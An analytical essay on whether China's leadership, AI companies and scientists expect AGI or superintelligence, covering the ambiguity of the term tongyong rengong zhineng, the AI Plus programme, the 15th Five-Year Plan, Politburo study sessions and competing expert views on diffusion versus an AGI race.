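# Do Chinese leaders, AI companies and scientists expect AGI and superintelligence?

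## Who is meant by China, and what is meant by AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual tasks. Several American companies say they are building it. China is the other country at the front of AI development, and specialists disagree about whether the people who run its government, companies and laboratories expect AGI too, how soon, and by what technical means. The answer matters for policy in Washington, where officials such as Interior Secretary Doug Burgum have spoken of an "AI arms race". As the newsletter ChinaTalk pointed out in early 2025, people who speak of a race to AGI assume that China is also trying to build it.

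In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian, a fellow at the Oxford China Policy Lab, advises anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI to first settle what they mean by AGI and who they mean by China.

### The vocabulary

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or something beyond it will arrive. Most current timelines are based on the progress of large models. "Large models" is the usual Chinese term for big neural networks that developers train on vast quantities of data, such as those behind chatbots. The term is standard in Chinese policy writing. CAICT, a state-backed research body, used it in the title of a 2023 report on governing such systems, according to DigiChina's *Lexicon*. Scaling means improving these models mainly by giving them more computing power ("compute"), data and parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network.

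Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some Chinese speakers distinguish it from AGI differently. In a China Daily interview excerpted in Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development*, the interviewee describes AGI as an information-processing tool at or near human level, and superintelligence as a conscious, life-like entity whose thoughts people would often not understand. Under these definitions, a person can consistently want AGI and fear superintelligence.

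Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. If this loop runs fast enough, it leads to an intelligence explosion, a very rapid growth in AI's ability. Chinese writers discuss both ideas. *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Risks to human survival and frontier AI research"), a finance-site column by Yu Huashen (2026), relays the forecast that automated researchers could make ten years of progress in one year or less. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", more loosely as "intelligence burst".

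Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some risks of this sort, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

In September 2026 the Trump administration began saying "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" to refer to all AI, so the term's use in diplomatic news since then is not evidence that anyone in Beijing expects machines to surpass humans. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry replied on 26 September that it "respects the U.S. formulation". Two days later, Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) described a new dialogue between the two governments under that name.

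### One Chinese phrase, two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" in the sense of "for general use". *Tongyong* is also the "General" in the Chinese name of General Motors. So the phrase can refer to a machine with the breadth of a human mind, or to software that handles many kinds of task where older software handled one.

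The 15th Five-Year Plan, China's central policy blueprint for 2026 to 2030, has a clause that shows the difference. The Chinese reads 探索通用人工智能发展路径. There are two defensible translations:

- "Explore paths for developing artificial general intelligence."
- "Explore paths for developing general-purpose AI."

The first reading commits the state, however tentatively, to research toward a machine as able as a person, while a better chatbot could satisfy the second. Specialists disagree about how to translate this clause. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of expert comments on the plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute translates it as "artificial general intelligence", while the writer Johanna Costigan uses "general-purpose AI" and argues that "general" describes the tool's uses. Much of the dispute over Beijing's aims is about which reading fits which official document.

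Other sources use *tongyong* AI in both senses. A translator at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in a note to CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI. This is consistent with a June 2024 article in the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2024) (China Electronics News), which described the industry as having already entered the *tongyong* stage, represented by large models. If *tongyong* meant AGI there, AGI would already have arrived, an unlikely thing to mention only in passing in an article about market size. But a University of Hong Kong glossary, HKU's *artificial general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧*, gives the phrase as the equivalent of the English term. And in January 2026 the Party newspaper, People's Daily, ran a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and the AI researcher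 Zeng Yi, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is watching super AI"). Peng sets *tongyong* AI beside superintelligence, which makes sense only if the phrase means something close to AGI.

Context usually helps show which sense a writer intends. Writers who add the Latin letters "AGI" or go on to discuss superintelligence probably mean the strong sense, while those who treat the technology as already on sale mean the weak one. Five-Year Plans contain neither clue, and in such cases "general AI" is the faithful translation.

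People in China also use the English abbreviation "AGI" loosely. Shanghai has an AGI Bar, which its owners advertise as being all about bubbles. Qian studied "Way to AGI", a community wiki with more than two million unique visitors, and found that it mostly teaches people to make money from AI products. Of the 129 foreign sources it recommends, three deal explicitly with AGI.

### The actors

The Politburo, 24 senior officials from the Party, the state and the military under Xi Jinping, sets the line that everyone below it must follow, and does so in very few words. Its first endorsement of general AI, in April 2023, was a single sentence in the published summary of a meeting. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translates it as a call to attach importance to developing general AI, build an "innovation ecosystem" and guard against risk. The Politburo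 also holds study sessions, where experts brief the leaders and Xi states the Party's position on a subject.

The State Council, the executive branch of government, turns the line into policy. Its main AI programme, AI Plus, aims to spread AI through almost every industry and part of society by 2035. The council set out the programme in 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. The ministries beneath it hand out research money and licences. The Cyberspace Administration, for instance, decides when a company may offer a chatbot to the public, and ChinaTalk reports that approval takes some firms several months. The national legislature passes the Five-Year Plan. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the legislature approved the current plan on 12 March 2026.

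City governments make their own AI plans. Many of the leading AI companies and institutes are in Beijing, whose municipal government is separate from the national leadership that journalists also call "Beijing". Heide describes how, within weeks of the Politburo's 2023 sentence, the municipal government issued plans to subsidise compute, pool training data and support research on general AI. Cities also set numerical targets for national slogans. In July 2026, Chongqing's five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), set a target of more than 250 billion yuan for the core of the city's "intelligent economy" by 2030, with over 90% adoption of new AI devices and agents. Local officials can measure these outcomes, but it is less clear how they would measure progress towards AGI.

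Private companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot train the models, and their founders choose what to work on. The state influences them more through incentives than orders. Charles Sun of Yale, writing in the DigiChina forum, cites a finance ministry proposal to treat domestic products as 20% cheaper when officials compare bids for government contracts. A company can respond by switching to Chinese chips and still pursue whatever kind of AI it likes.

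State-funded institutes face less market pressure. Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision scientist who had spent much of his career at American universities, founded the one named for AGI, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, in September 2020. According to its own *迈向通用人工智能* (2026) ("Towards general AI"), the institute set up a national key laboratory with Peking University in 2023, and its simulated child, Tong Tong, appeared in the Beijing city government's 2024 work report.

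University scientists control little beyond their own laboratories, but they supply ideas, and leaders consult them. Gao Wen, who heads the Pengcheng Laboratory, once briefed Xi on AI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that not all policy comes from Xi, and that intellectuals help to frame it before officials write it down. The categories also overlap. Zhu runs the institute, holds a deanship at Peking University and sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a political advisory body. It would be a mistake to treat what Zhu says in any of these roles as the view of "China".

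### Possible, near, decisive

"Believing in AGI" can mean at least three things: believing that AGI is possible, that it is near, or that it would overturn the balance of power between states. These are separate beliefs, but writers conflate them because people who hold one often hold the others, especially in San Francisco.

A vice-minister in Beijing might think that no law of nature rules out a machine as clever as a person, and expect one around 2050, after discoveries that nobody has yet made. She might also expect it to spread slowly, as electricity did, with each country copying the others' advances within a year or two. She would fund an institute, agree to include the word "explore" in a plan, and spend the rest of her budget on getting today's models into hospitals and factories. She could truthfully say she believes in AGI, even though nothing she did would look like a race to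 build it.

If she expects AGI by 2029, she has reason to worry about jobs, safety rules and the supply of chips, but that timeline alone gives her no reason to think the first to build it will dominate the rest. Pooling the country's chips in one giant secret project makes sense only if she believes that too.

ChinaTalk defines being "AGI-pilled" as believing that AI able to surpass humans across essentially all relevant domains is possible and will probably emerge within years rather than decades, which would justify large investment. In early 2025 it concluded that there was no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected such AI that soon. That conclusion could be right even if the vice-minister exists.

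Strategic language about AI in general also doesn't show that Chinese leaders believe AGI would be decisive. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the new Five-Year Plan, compared with six in the previous one, and notes its military metaphors and talk of winning the "strategic initiative". But a government could use the same language if it had only factory robots and better drones in mind.

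### What counts as evidence

Outsiders cannot observe what China's leaders expect, so they have to infer it from indirect signs, some much stronger than others. A reasonable ranking of these signs, from strongest to weakest, follows.

1. **Leaders' own words.** These are the only direct statements of what leaders think, or at least of what they want others to think they think. They are rare, staff draft them with care, and they tend to concern risk or development in general. In September 2026 the minister of state security published an essay listing six principal risks from AI, among them a threat to the security of the political regime, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. An essay like that is good evidence of worry about AI and poor evidence of a timeline.
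2. **Budgets.** Money is harder to fake than rhetoric, and its size and concentration say something about urgency. Its purpose is another matter. ChinaTalk's example is the $47 billion third round of China's semiconductor fund, which makes sense for someone who expects AGI and equally for someone who wants cars and missiles free of foreign chips.
3. **Plans.** They show what officials have orders to do, and the relative weight of different goals. Costigan observes that general AI appears in the Five-Year Plan but not in the government's work report for 2026, which suggests a long-term interest with no deadline. But many hands negotiate a plan's wording, and vagueness is often what they agree on.
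4. **Party media commentary.** After a major announcement, Party newspapers explain what it meant, so a commentary can clear up an ambiguous phrase. The difficulty is knowing who stands behind it. When the Party journal *Qiushi* carried a warning about an intelligence explosion in November 2026, jacquesthibs noted that it might be the journal's own view and no shift in policy.
5. **Surveys.** A good survey is the best guide to the spread of timelines among researchers, and can catch doubts that prominent people keep to themselves. Researchers do not set the budget, however.
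6. **Founders' interviews.** They come last here because founders do not speak for the state. On what the companies are attempting they belong near the top, with a discount for salesmanship. Zhu says that most company people who talk about AGI use the word to raise funds, in remarks that appear in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. Zhu leads a rival research programme, so that remark needs a discount of its own. Geopolitechs adds that companies often have no shared definition of AGI, and that what their people say about it is frequently personal opinion.

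Chinese leaders say far less about AGI than American executives do. Their silence would suggest that they don't expect AGI only if leaders who did expect it would say so, and in a one-party state they have several reasons not to. Officials treat a remark from the top as an instruction, so if Xi called AGI imminent, every province would have to produce an AGI programme. No opposition or independent press can force leaders to answer. The believer in ChinaTalk's staged debate suggests that Beijing would also rather not alarm Washington. In the CSET translation, Zhu argues that the American account of AI, in which data, compute and chips are insurmountable barriers for everyone else, drains other countries' confidence and draws capital to the United States. An official who agreed might avoid American talk of AGI while fully expecting AGI.

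Silence from Chinese leaders is only weak evidence that they do not expect AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that a leadership that expected AGI soon would keep quiet about it 80% of the time, and one that did not would keep quiet 95% of the time. An observer who initially put the probability of belief at 50% should lower it to about 46% after hearing nothing. Silence is also no evidence for a hidden Chinese Manhattan Project, which Geopolitechs describes as the most extreme of the guesses foreigners make when they hear nothing. An absence of spending would be stronger evidence of disbelief, since a leadership that expected AGI within a few years would have to prepare for it somehow.

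### Four views

Four positions recur in the debate. The first is that Beijing wants useful AI and is not pursuing AGI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) portrays officials as focused on wide domestic adoption that they can monitor and steer. The second is that the leadership has made AGI a national aim, as the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argued in October 2025. The third, held by some company founders, is that AGI will come from large models. One of them, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI." The fourth is that general intelligence will come, but not from large models alone. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects the arguments of scientists who hold this view.

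Only the two accounts of Beijing's intentions contradict each other. The founders and scientists disagree about engineering, and either group could be right whatever the Politburo thinks.

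## The view that Beijing wants useful AI and is not pursuing AGI

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said in June 2026 on the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* that people in China are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He meant that Beijing takes AI very seriously and wants it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, but does not build its policy around a machine as capable as a person.

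Several people had reached the same conclusion earlier. In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, and the Skeptic argued for this view and won. That May, Will Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, described Beijing's policy as adoption over AGI. In September 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke made the same case in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and saw current methods as a promising step that would probably fall short of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also thought it unclear whether the top leaders want AGI. In their account, American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China as an argument against regulation. Their reading of Beijing may be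 right, but it also suits their aim of getting Washington to cooperate with Beijing on safety.

Rinehart starts with a question from Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University, who asked at a think-tank event why America's lead in AI hadn't done more damage to its relations with China. Krejsa said that if he were Xi, and heard what American labs say about AI transforming the economy, he would find even a slim American lead "nearly intolerable". If Beijing wants useful AI and is not pursuing AGI, the simplest answer is that Xi doesn't believe the labs.

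Chan's February 2026 essay, *Does China care about AGI?*, sets out the argument in most detail. He found little about AGI in the main national documents. The 2017 AI plan mentions theories of AGI once, in passing, and AI Plus never does. Chan finds this puzzling, because the founders of China's AI companies talk about AGI constantly. He suggests that policymakers are unsure whether today's methods lead to AGI and don't think the first country to reach it would keep an insurmountable lead. He also thinks they see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, rather than a rupture in human history.

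### What AI Plus asks officials to do

The State Council issued the AI Plus policy on 21 August 2025 as "opinions", a form of instruction to lower levels of government, and addressed it to every province and ministry. The policy covers science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. The council wants specific applications in these fields, including AI for crop breeding, agricultural drones, virtual teachers, health assistants, companionship apps, carbon-market monitoring and automated paperwork in government offices. The section on global cooperation is mostly about open-source technology and help for poorer countries.

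The policy has three dates:

- **2027:** broad integration of AI with the six fields, and an adoption rate above 70% for new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user).
- **2030:** an adoption rate above 90%, with the "intelligent economy" as a major source of growth.
- **2035:** a full transition to an intelligent economy and society.

The council's 90% target is for the adoption of smart devices and agents. VandeHei overstates it by writing that China aims to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. The council does not explain how officials should measure adoption. Its examples of smart devices include cars, phones, computers, wearables and household gadgets, so people replacing their old phones as usual would go some way towards meeting the target.

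The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning ministry, coordinates the programme, and every region and department must carry it out in a way that suits local conditions. The council does not name an official responsible for missed targets or give ministries individual quotas. Follow-up documents add some detail. The industry ministry and seven other bodies, including the internet regulator and the agency that supervises state-owned companies, issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (MIIT, 2026). One of its goals is to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", in CSET's translation. Local governments then copy the national numbers, as Chongqing did with the 90% figure.

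A few lines of AI Plus are consistent with pursuing AGI, but also with wanting only better factory software. In them, the council backs research along several technical paths, new model architectures and "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing cluster technology", and it encourages researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories".

The passage on work is better evidence about timelines. The council expects AI to create new jobs and wants it used in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. It also asks for retraining and for assessments of the risk to employment. These are plans for a labour market that will still need most people in 2035. A government that expected machines to match humans at most intellectual work by 2030 would need very different plans for jobs, though it might not publish them.

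### Why spreading a technology might matter more than inventing it

The economic reasoning behind AI Plus is that a country's gain from a technology is proportional both to how good the technology is and to how many people use it. Suppose one country has the better model, which raises each user's output by 30%, but only 10% of its workers use it. Its total output rises by about 3%. A rival's model raises each user's output by only 20%, but 60% of its workers use it, so its total output rises by 12%. To match that without adding users, the first country would need a model that raised each user's output by 120%, four times as much as its current one.

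R. David Edelman of MIT, who worked on technology policy in the Obama administration, argued along these lines on the same podcast as Chan: "it's the diffusion of AI where the power actually lies." In his view, a model with perfect benchmark scores does little for a country if it stays in a laboratory or if companies won't pay much to use it. Edelman cited 5G, the mobile network standard, as a precedent. The United States built 5G networks widely, but its security officials despaired because the country relied on foreign hardware. Chan compares AI Plus with Internet Plus, a 2015 programme for getting Chinese industries and public services online. He writes that nobody "won" the internet, and that what mattered in the long run was who made the most of it.

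China also has its own reasons to care about adoption. Its population has shrunk for four years in a row, as VandeHei notes, and more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that Beijing wants to move the economy away from low-cost exports. Adoption still has plenty of room to grow. One contributor to DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan cites figures from the state-backed institute CAICT that put the rate of cloud use at about 28% in China and roughly 60% in the United States.

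Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fit this strategy well. Edelman says some American companies run Chinese ones despite feeling uneasy about it, because they cost 5% as much as the American alternatives.

The diffusion argument also depends on China losing little by coming second, and Chinese technologists often say it would lose little. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, told a conference at Tsinghua University in early 2026 that Chinese teams can rapidly replicate a technical path once someone has shown that it works, and he gave electric vehicles as an example. Chan quotes this as evidence that China doesn't view AGI as winner-takes-all in the way Washington does, although Yao is a company scientist and doesn't speak for the government.

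This reasoning would fail in an intelligence explosion. The leading country's model could become ten times as useful while the follower was still installing last year's version, and there might be no time to copy it. If Beijing expected this soon, it would be unwise to rely on diffusion, so its reliance on diffusion is some evidence that it doesn't. The evidence is not strong, because a country short of advanced chips has good reason to compete on adoption whatever it believes about AGI. Chan's Brookings article *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' pursuit of goals other than AGI partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to constraints on the industry.

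### How a government in a hurry would behave

ChinaTalk's Skeptic relied more on what officials had done than on economics. When the Believer brought up the Politburo's 2023 sentence on general AI, the Skeptic replied that a People's Daily article a couple of months later had contrasted general AI with "specialized" AI that handles one kind of task. On that reading, the Politburo used "general AI" to mean systems like ChatGPT, which was then a few months old.

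Chan relies on the same article, but the passage he quotes doesn't fully support him. The passage equates general AI with "strong AI", which generalises "in a human-like way" and can solve new problems creatively, and this is closer to AGI than to a versatile chatbot. According to ChinaTalk, the article also described general AI as being in its "early stages". Its author may have thought that the models of 2023 were the first general AI and that something more like a human mind would follow.

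The Skeptic's other examples are stronger. The industry ministry included AGI in a round of research funding, but listed it alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, and envisaged computing clusters that were tiny by American standards. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, its founder Liang Wenfeng met Premier Li Qiang, supposedly to discuss the government's annual work report. The report mentioned AI Plus, as the previous year's had, along with wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. When Xi met entrepreneurs soon afterwards, hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats.

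In ChinaTalk's debate, the Believer responded by citing Gao Wen, who had once briefed Xi. Gao wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was in a transition "from weak AI to strong AI", and called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers. ChinaTalk still sided with the Skeptic, but said it would reconsider if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources and changed their tone in public.

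Chan argued in a February 2026 essay that if Beijing were sprinting towards AGI, it would have rushed to import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could. Instead, it was still weighing imports against the needs of its own chipmakers. It would also have taken over Alibaba's and Tencent's data centres to pool their compute. Its national compute network is instead a slow attempt to make better use of scattered capacity. And it would have told companies to stop giving away their best models, but it was promoting open source at home and abroad.

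By the summer of 2026, the point about open source looked weaker. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, notes public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models. Lab leaders at the conference said the government had not pressed them to close their models, and Xi again praised open source. Export restrictions could have many motives besides AGI, but Chan had said that a turn away from open models should make people reconsider.

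Chan also doubts that Beijing is running a secret AGI programme, partly because local governments and state think tanks use the Chinese term for AGI openly, and state-run institutes in several cities have AGI in their names. This is a fair point against secrecy, but it is in tension with his claim that AGI is missing from Chinese policy. He has to argue that most of these officials mean only general-purpose AI, and he concedes that the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence does mean AGI.

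### The Politburo's study session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, six and a half years after the first. Party staff choose an expert to speak at these sessions and prepare the lecture with him, which can take three months and as many as three dress rehearsals, according to ChinaTalk. The public gets only a summary of Xi's closing remarks.

The lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who works on computer vision and pattern recognition and has recently become interested in robotics and industrial automation. Xi's main themes were self-reliance and "application-orientation". The official summary had the second idea in its title, whereas the 2018 summary had used similar phrases, such as "problem-orientation", much less prominently. Xi called for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software, coordinated planning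 of compute, more data sharing and closer links between AI research and industry, but he did not mention AGI.

DigiChina asked a group of specialists how they interpreted it. Loke thought Xi had confirmed her view that China believes it can win through adoption and had declined to put key resources behind a few chosen AGI champions. Paul Triolo gave more weight to the passage on chips, which he read as a response to American controls and to a growing sense that the United States meant to reach AGI first and use the advantage against China. "For Xi and the Politburo, game on for AI supremacy," he wrote. Johanna Costigan thought policymakers were "tacitly supportive" of AGI, as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. ChinaTalk called the session "a continuation of ambiguity". Xi had set no single technological goal, but national planning of compute would also be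 needed for a push toward general intelligence.

Helen Toner of CSET noted that the summary doesn't mention generative AI, large language models, reasoning models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. She took this, and the choice of an "old-school" researcher as lecturer, as signs that the Politburo had no special interest in the newer developments, at least in what it showed outsiders. But Chinese regulators had been writing rules for generative AI since 2023, so the leaders clearly knew and cared about it. They may have left out AGI for the same reasons they left out large language models.

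The choice of Zheng to lecture the Politburo is also ambiguous. As late as 2021, he said the last of AI's three major challenges was to give machines "self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their situations and behaviors". Gao Wen, who gave the 2018 lecture, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on the security risks of AGI. Both scientists who have lectured the Politburo on AI have discussed machines far beyond today's, and Party staff presumably knew that when they chose them.

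### Doubts inside the elite

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's Skeptic quoted this as proof that Beijing does not think in terms of a race, while the Believer dismissed it as diplomacy. Ding did say something similar to a foreign audience. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by an American AI-safety institute, reports that he told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Ding's remarks are evidence that Beijing dislikes the idea of a race. His warning also suggests that he expects AI to be more than a handy tool, but it leaves open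 how powerful he expects it to become.

At a conference on cities in July 2025, Xi complained that officials kept proposing the same few projects in AI, compute and electric vehicles, and asked whether it made sense for all the provinces to build up these industries. He was objecting to thirty provinces building the same thing, though people sometimes cite the remark as a sign that he has doubts about AI. His complaint also covered electric vehicles, an industry in which China leads the world. The new Five-Year Plan follows this up with a directive to coordinate where computing infrastructure goes, which the DigiChina forum describes as an attempt to stop local officials from wasting capital on ill-considered data centres.

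*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu 2025) collects other doubts from officials, economists and scientists. Several of them share Xi's worry about duplication. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that a rush into AI could end in overcapacity and bad debts. Others think the technology is overrated. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, said in April 2025 that large models were still far from being real production tools, and Mei Hong of Peking University complained that people generalise from isolated successes.

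The economists in Fu's collection mostly doubt the returns from AI. Wu Xiaoying of Peking University compares AI with the Solow paradox, the economist Robert Solow's observation in the 1980s that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The Tencent Research Institute argues that much of the growth people credit to AI comes from spending on it, not from higher productivity. Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences worries instead that automation displaces workers and that the gains don't reach them.

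Fu overstates the case when he calls scepticism about large models "the prevailing consensus" among Chinese experts. The survey behind that phrase dates from March 2023, before any Chinese company had released a chatbot, and Fu concedes in a note that some experts may have changed their minds. The sceptics he cites also disagree with each other about AGI, and someone who thinks provinces are wasting money on data centres can still expect machines to surpass humans. One of the sceptics, Zhu Songchun, runs an institute to build AGI, and another, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, warns that large models pose "existential risks".

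Two essays from 2026 argue for useful AI in the Party's own vocabulary. In June the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao* ran *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), a set of three pieces by academics. In the first, the computer scientist Yang Jianlei of Beihang University argues from Marxist theory, in which the tools people work with measure how far an economy has developed. Yang writes that AI is a new "production tool" with no consciousness or moral responsibility of its own. He dismisses both the panic about machines replacing humans and the belief that algorithms solve everything. He argues that China should avoid "large-model worship", meaning the pursuit of ever more parameters, and should favour small specialised models that industry can use. In a September essay on AI's development and governance, Zhou Li (2026) likewise called AI first of all an advanced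 tool that humans created, and a force for raising productivity.

Yang also wants China to concentrate its forces on large models, high-end chips and the basic theory of AI. In the journal's next piece, Wang Xiaowei takes a different view, writing that nobody should regard AI as an ordinary technical upgrade, because it changes humanity's basic situation. The editors presented the three pieces as different angles, so Yang's essay is evidence that the tool view is respectable in Party circles, but only weak evidence that it is the Party line.

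Jiang Yuhao made the productivity argument again in the autumn of 2026, in the Chinese journal *Cultural Aspect*. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises it as three paradoxes. Companies have spent enormous sums on AI, but the efficiency gains have stayed inside the technology sector. AI can handle only knowledge that people can write down, but much skilled work depends on knowledge they can't, a problem economists call Polanyi's paradox. A few giant companies steer research towards replacing workers, though tools that made workers better at their jobs would do more good.

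Jiang's first paradox is serious, although productivity figures lag behind any new technology and are a poor guide to where it will end up. The second rests on an outdated view of what AI can do. Jiang describes models as limited to jobs such as editing documents and summarising meetings, but Zhou's essay, from about the same time, lists Chinese models near the top of world rankings for software engineering and for reasoning about security flaws. Jiang's criticism is in any case aimed mainly at the United States. He recommends AI Plus as the remedy, arguing that open-source models let small firms and ordinary workers adapt AI to their own trades.

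### Wanting applications while expecting AGI

A government can push today's AI into every factory and also expect AGI. The Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that Beijing was doing both, and was fusing the two aims instead of choosing between them. Yang's essay describes one way this might work, with adoption driving research. He expects China's many complicated industrial problems to force improvements in chips, algorithms and models. His argument doesn't rule out those improvements leading to human-level AI. AI Plus is evidence of Beijing's first priority, but it isn't enough on its own to establish whether Beijing expects AGI later.

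Much of the best-known evidence is also getting old. ChinaTalk warned that its debate was a snapshot of early 2025, and the study session, AI Plus and the Wire China essay date from later that year. Since then, the Five-Year Plan has included its clause on general AI, Xi has called for measures "to forestall loss of control" in a July 2026 speech, and *Qiushi* has published its warning about an intelligence explosion. AI also seems to have risen among Beijing's priorities. ChinaTalk's verdict described it as one of many technologies the government cared about, but in September 2026 Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it "far and away the technology they care the most about".

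Sheehan was speaking to Derek Thompson for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026). Thompson reports that experts used to insist that China wasn't AGI-pilled, but that their certainty "is weakening". The new evidence in his article is mostly about companies and researchers, and includes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder tells investors he is committed to AGI, and a growing number of Chinese papers on AI that could govern its own improvement. Martin Chorzempa, who calls himself an outlier for thinking that the Chinese are more AGI-pilled than most people believe, is also talking about firms. Sheehan's view of the political leadership is close to Chan's. He says that American observers fit every new development into a story that ends in AGI, and that China's leaders do not.

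None of the developments of 2026 amounts to a central AGI project or a state takeover of private data centres, so the claim that Beijing isn't racing has held up better than the claim that its leaders don't expect AGI. Chan himself stated the second claim quite narrowly in *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan 2026), which appeared in August, eleven weeks before the *Qiushi* warning. He wrote that policymakers do not see superintelligent systems "as being just around the corner", which is compatible with expecting AGI in the late 2030s.

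## The view that Beijing has made AGI a national aim

Matthew Johnson, in an October 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, accepts that Beijing wants AI in every factory and government office, but argues that it also wants AGI. He describes wide deployment and breakthroughs in general models as "inseparable pillars" of Beijing's strategy, each supporting the other. In his account, deployment brings the growth on which the Party's legitimacy depends, and the breakthroughs would eventually give China an AGI that no foreign government could withhold. If he is right, AI Plus covers only the deployment half of the strategy, so its length and detail are not evidence that Beijing isn't pursuing AGI.

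Johnson also responds to people who see no Chinese Manhattan Project. He expects AGI to come from what officials call the "new national system" (新型举国体制), in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and competitions, and sets standards for testing models, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products. A government working this way would not need to seize private data centres or build a secret laboratory. This makes the theory hard to test, because a new computing centre in Inner Mongolia would be equally consistent with a government pursuing AGI and one that wanted only better factory software.

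The wording of official texts is more useful for telling the two apart. The phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) has appeared in increasingly authoritative Chinese documents. In 2017 it was on a list of research topics, in 2023 the Politburo used it, and in March 2026 it entered the Five-Year Plan. Johnson wrote five months before the plan came out, and someone relying on AI Plus, which doesn't contain the phrase, would not have expected it in the plan. But each of these texts also has a weaker reading.

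### From the 2017 plan to Gao Wen

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, published in July 2017, includes the research topic 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, which Johnson translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". He pairs this with another goal in the plan, AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力), and concludes that generalizable intelligence was a core research target from the start. But "generalization" is an ordinary machine learning term for doing well on examples that a system did not see in training, which even a good spam filter does.

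The word *tongyong* ("general-purpose") doesn't settle the matter either. Nearly all AI systems in 2017 did a single job, so building a general-purpose one was a worthwhile research goal in itself. Qian concedes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a guest essay for ChinaTalk, that this weaker reading was safe at the time. Johnson is inconsistent on the point, since he writes later in his article that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the phrase by name.

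Johnson's reading of Xi's first study session on AI, in October 2018, has a similar problem. Xi told scientists there to venture into the "uncharted zones" (无人区) of the field, and Johnson writes that the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". By that standard, almost any speech in favour of basic research would presuppose AGI ambitions.

On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo called for China to "attach importance to the development of general AI" (要重视通用人工智能发展), foster an innovation ecosystem and guard against risk. The wording appeared in the summary of a regular meeting on the economy, directly after a sentence on electric cars and charging points. A brief mention of general AI alongside other promising new products makes more sense if the Politburo meant systems like ChatGPT than if it meant AGI, a machine as able as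 a person.

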